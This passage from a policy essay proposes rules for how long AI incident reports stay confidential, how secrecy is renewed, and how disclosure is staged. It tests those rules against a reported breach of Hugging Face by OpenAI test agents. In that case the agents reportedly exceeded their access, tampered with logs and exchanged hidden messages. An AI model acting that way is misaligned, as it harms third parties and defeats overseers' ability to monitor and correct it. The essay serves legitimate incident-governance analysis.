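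Active harm is the strongest reason to release information quickly, but the people who see the harm may not know its cause. Hugging Face saw the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know either until a week later. Anyone who sees the harm should therefore be able to trigger the release of protective advice without first proving who caused it. Companies can also delay the release by saying they have "no evidence" of harm when they have not looked very hard.

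Once a rival releases a model with the same dangerous capability, secrecy protects very little. But it is difficult to judge whether two models are equally capable, and a developer may benefit from concluding that they are. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. A rival's release should therefore end secrecy about the general finding, but it shouldn't excuse the developer from its safeguards. A rival that gives access only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, hasn't made the capability available to attackers.

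California's law already prevents a developer from dismissing dangerous instructions just because a competitor's chatbot gives them too. When deciding whether a model creates a catastrophic risk, a developer may ignore information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the source is another foundation model.

The remaining trigger is a regulator's decision. This lets officials weigh the dangers of a particular case, which a fixed release date doesn't allow, but they may be slow or have too little information. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI and METR published their main reports 16 days later, including the evidence that agents had tampered with logs. The office may have had information that the public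 lacked, and its answer may have been right anyway. But officials should be able to revise such a decision, and making release depend on it alone would be risky, partly because a regulator that ignored an early warning would have its own reason to withhold the information.

Most information should stay secret only until a set deadline, which an official can extend, or until a fix is confirmed, whichever comes first. If the information leaks, someone else discovers it independently, or the risk is already causing harm, protective advice should be published immediately, but the timetable for releasing everything else should not change.

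### Who should have to renew secrecy

Confidentiality should expire unless whoever wants it requests an extension. The company knows what is in the file and why it is sensitive, while an outsider would have to argue for releasing something they have never seen. The SEC's confidentiality orders expire in this way, whereas the state AI laws keep incident reports secret with no end date.

Suppose an incident report stays secret for 60 days at first, and each renewal can extend that by up to a year. A company that wanted to keep the report secret for five years would have to justify it five times. That is a modest amount of work for a serious incident, but most companies probably wouldn't bother to renew secrecy for reports that were no longer sensitive. For each renewal, the regulator could publish an order with the new end date and a general reason. The main risk is that companies would submit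 the same boilerplate every year and an overworked regulator would approve it. To discourage this, the rules could require companies to explain in each request what has changed since the last one and why releasing a redacted version isn't enough.

What happens when a company misses a deadline to renew secrecy has to depend on the information. If it is an old account of a failed monitor, the regulator can publish it. For information such as instructions for making a pathogen, a missed deadline should lead to a review by a named official, and the information should stay secret until the review is finished.

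The only information that needs to stay secret indefinitely is instructions for mass-casualty weapons (including any that a jailbroken model produced), victims' private data, and the names of employees who reported a problem in confidence. Passwords and keys can stay secret too, though the company should replace them instead of relying on secrecy. In all these cases, the regulator can still publish that an incident happened, when it happened, and what kind of information it has withheld. Trade secrets don't need indefinite protection, since most details of how a company trained a model lose their commercial value within a few years.

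If information can stay secret indefinitely, someone also has to keep the original document. California and New York require developers to retain the unredacted text of published documents for five years, after which a company could apparently delete it and leave later reviewers with nothing to examine. Illinois has a better rule for audit reports, which developers must keep for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A simpler rule would require companies to keep the unredacted version of any document for as long as part of it is secret.

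### Staged release

A company usually can't write an accurate full account in the first few days, and people who are in danger can't wait for one. Staged release deals with this by splitting the account into three parts:

1. Within days, the developer sends a short notice to the victim and the regulator, and tells the public that something happened. The notice gives the date, the kind of event and any steps people should take, and says which facts are still uncertain.
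2. The developer then sends the regulator a full confidential report with the timeline, the cause, earlier warnings and technical details.
3. After the repair or at the deadline, the developer publishes an account based on the confidential report, marking each redaction and giving the reason for it.

The first two stages are close to Arnold and Llerena's suggestion of a brief notice with the details to follow. They also answer much of the Frontier Model Forum's objection to short deadlines. The forum worries about deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, and a brief notice doesn't have to include it. California's current form covers roughly the contents of a first notice, but the law has no second stage.

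OpenAI released its account of the Hugging Face attack in stages, though no law required it to. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) identified its models as the attackers and said they had reached the internet through a flaw in third-party software, which it didn't name. A week later it identified the software as Artifactory and added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. It also clarified that the model it had first called "pre-release" was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It published the technical report on August 26.

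The early notice was useful even though it was incomplete, and the later corrections did no visible harm. But OpenAI chose what to disclose at each stage. The July notice and updates didn't mention the agents' message board or the earlier alerts. The technical report refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1". That is a reasonable way to protect a third party, but under staged release OpenAI would also have to explain why it withheld the name.

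The confidential second stage was the weakest part. Mission Local reports that the investigators from METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A company might be nervous about publishing such findings while lawsuits are possible, but that is a good argument for giving them to a regulator confidentially, not for leaving them out of every report.

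### The Hugging Face breach under five deadlines

The next table applies five deadlines from earlier sections to the breach, counting from three start dates. The first, July 16, is when Hugging Face announced the attack, and is included only for illustration. The second, July 20, is when OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, and is the best date for OpenAI's discovery. The third, June 27, is when OpenAI's responders first traced suspicious activity to agents in a cybersecurity test.

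| Period | Where it comes from | From July 16 | From July 20 | From June 27 | Did the clock legally start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | New York and Illinois laws | July 19 | July 23 | June 30 | No, neither law was in effect |
| Four business days | SEC rule for listed companies | July 22 | July 24 | July 2 | No, OpenAI isn't listed |
| Seven days | Google's policy for flaws under attack | July 23 | July 27 | July 4 | No, a voluntary policy for software flaws |
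| 15 days | California's SB 53 | July 31 | August 4 | July 12 | No, according to California |
| 90 days | Project Zero's policy | October 14 | October 18 | September 25 | No, a voluntary policy for software flaws |

The breach did not legally trigger any of these deadlines. Even if the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, officials there might also have decided that OpenAI had nothing to report, because both laws define an incident as California's does. If OpenAI had been publicly listed, its four days would have started only when it decided that the breach was material to investors. Google's and Project Zero's disclosure periods could apply to the flaws in Artifactory, but not to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

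The only reporting deadline that may have applied is in the EU's Code of Practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI discovered the breach on July 20, its report would have been due by July 25. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but the date of that notice isn't public, and lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI was required to give it.

OpenAI beat every deadline in the table if they are counted from July 20. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Its full report came after 37 days, within the 60 days suggested above for an incident with an outside victim. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A requirement to give notice within 72 hours of discovery would not have made OpenAI act faster in this case.

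If the deadlines had been counted from June 27, a 72-hour notice would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the break-in began. California's 15 days would have ended on July 12, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. For this incident, the starting date mattered more than the length of the period, which legislators have mostly competed over. Moving the starting date from July 20 to June 27 brings every calendar-day deadline forward by 23 days, whereas replacing California's period with New York's brings the deadline forward by only 12.

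On June 30, OpenAI could have reported that agents in a cybersecurity test were using internal software to exchange messages and reach other parts of its network. There had not been a break-in, but this was a control incident under the later federal definition, or at least a near miss. A regulator might have done nothing with the report, but other developers could have checked their own test environments for the same behaviour.

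The Medicare breach is a simpler case because OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12. Under the 72-hour rule in the first table, Services Australia would have heard about it by August 15 at the latest, 26 days before OpenAI's email.
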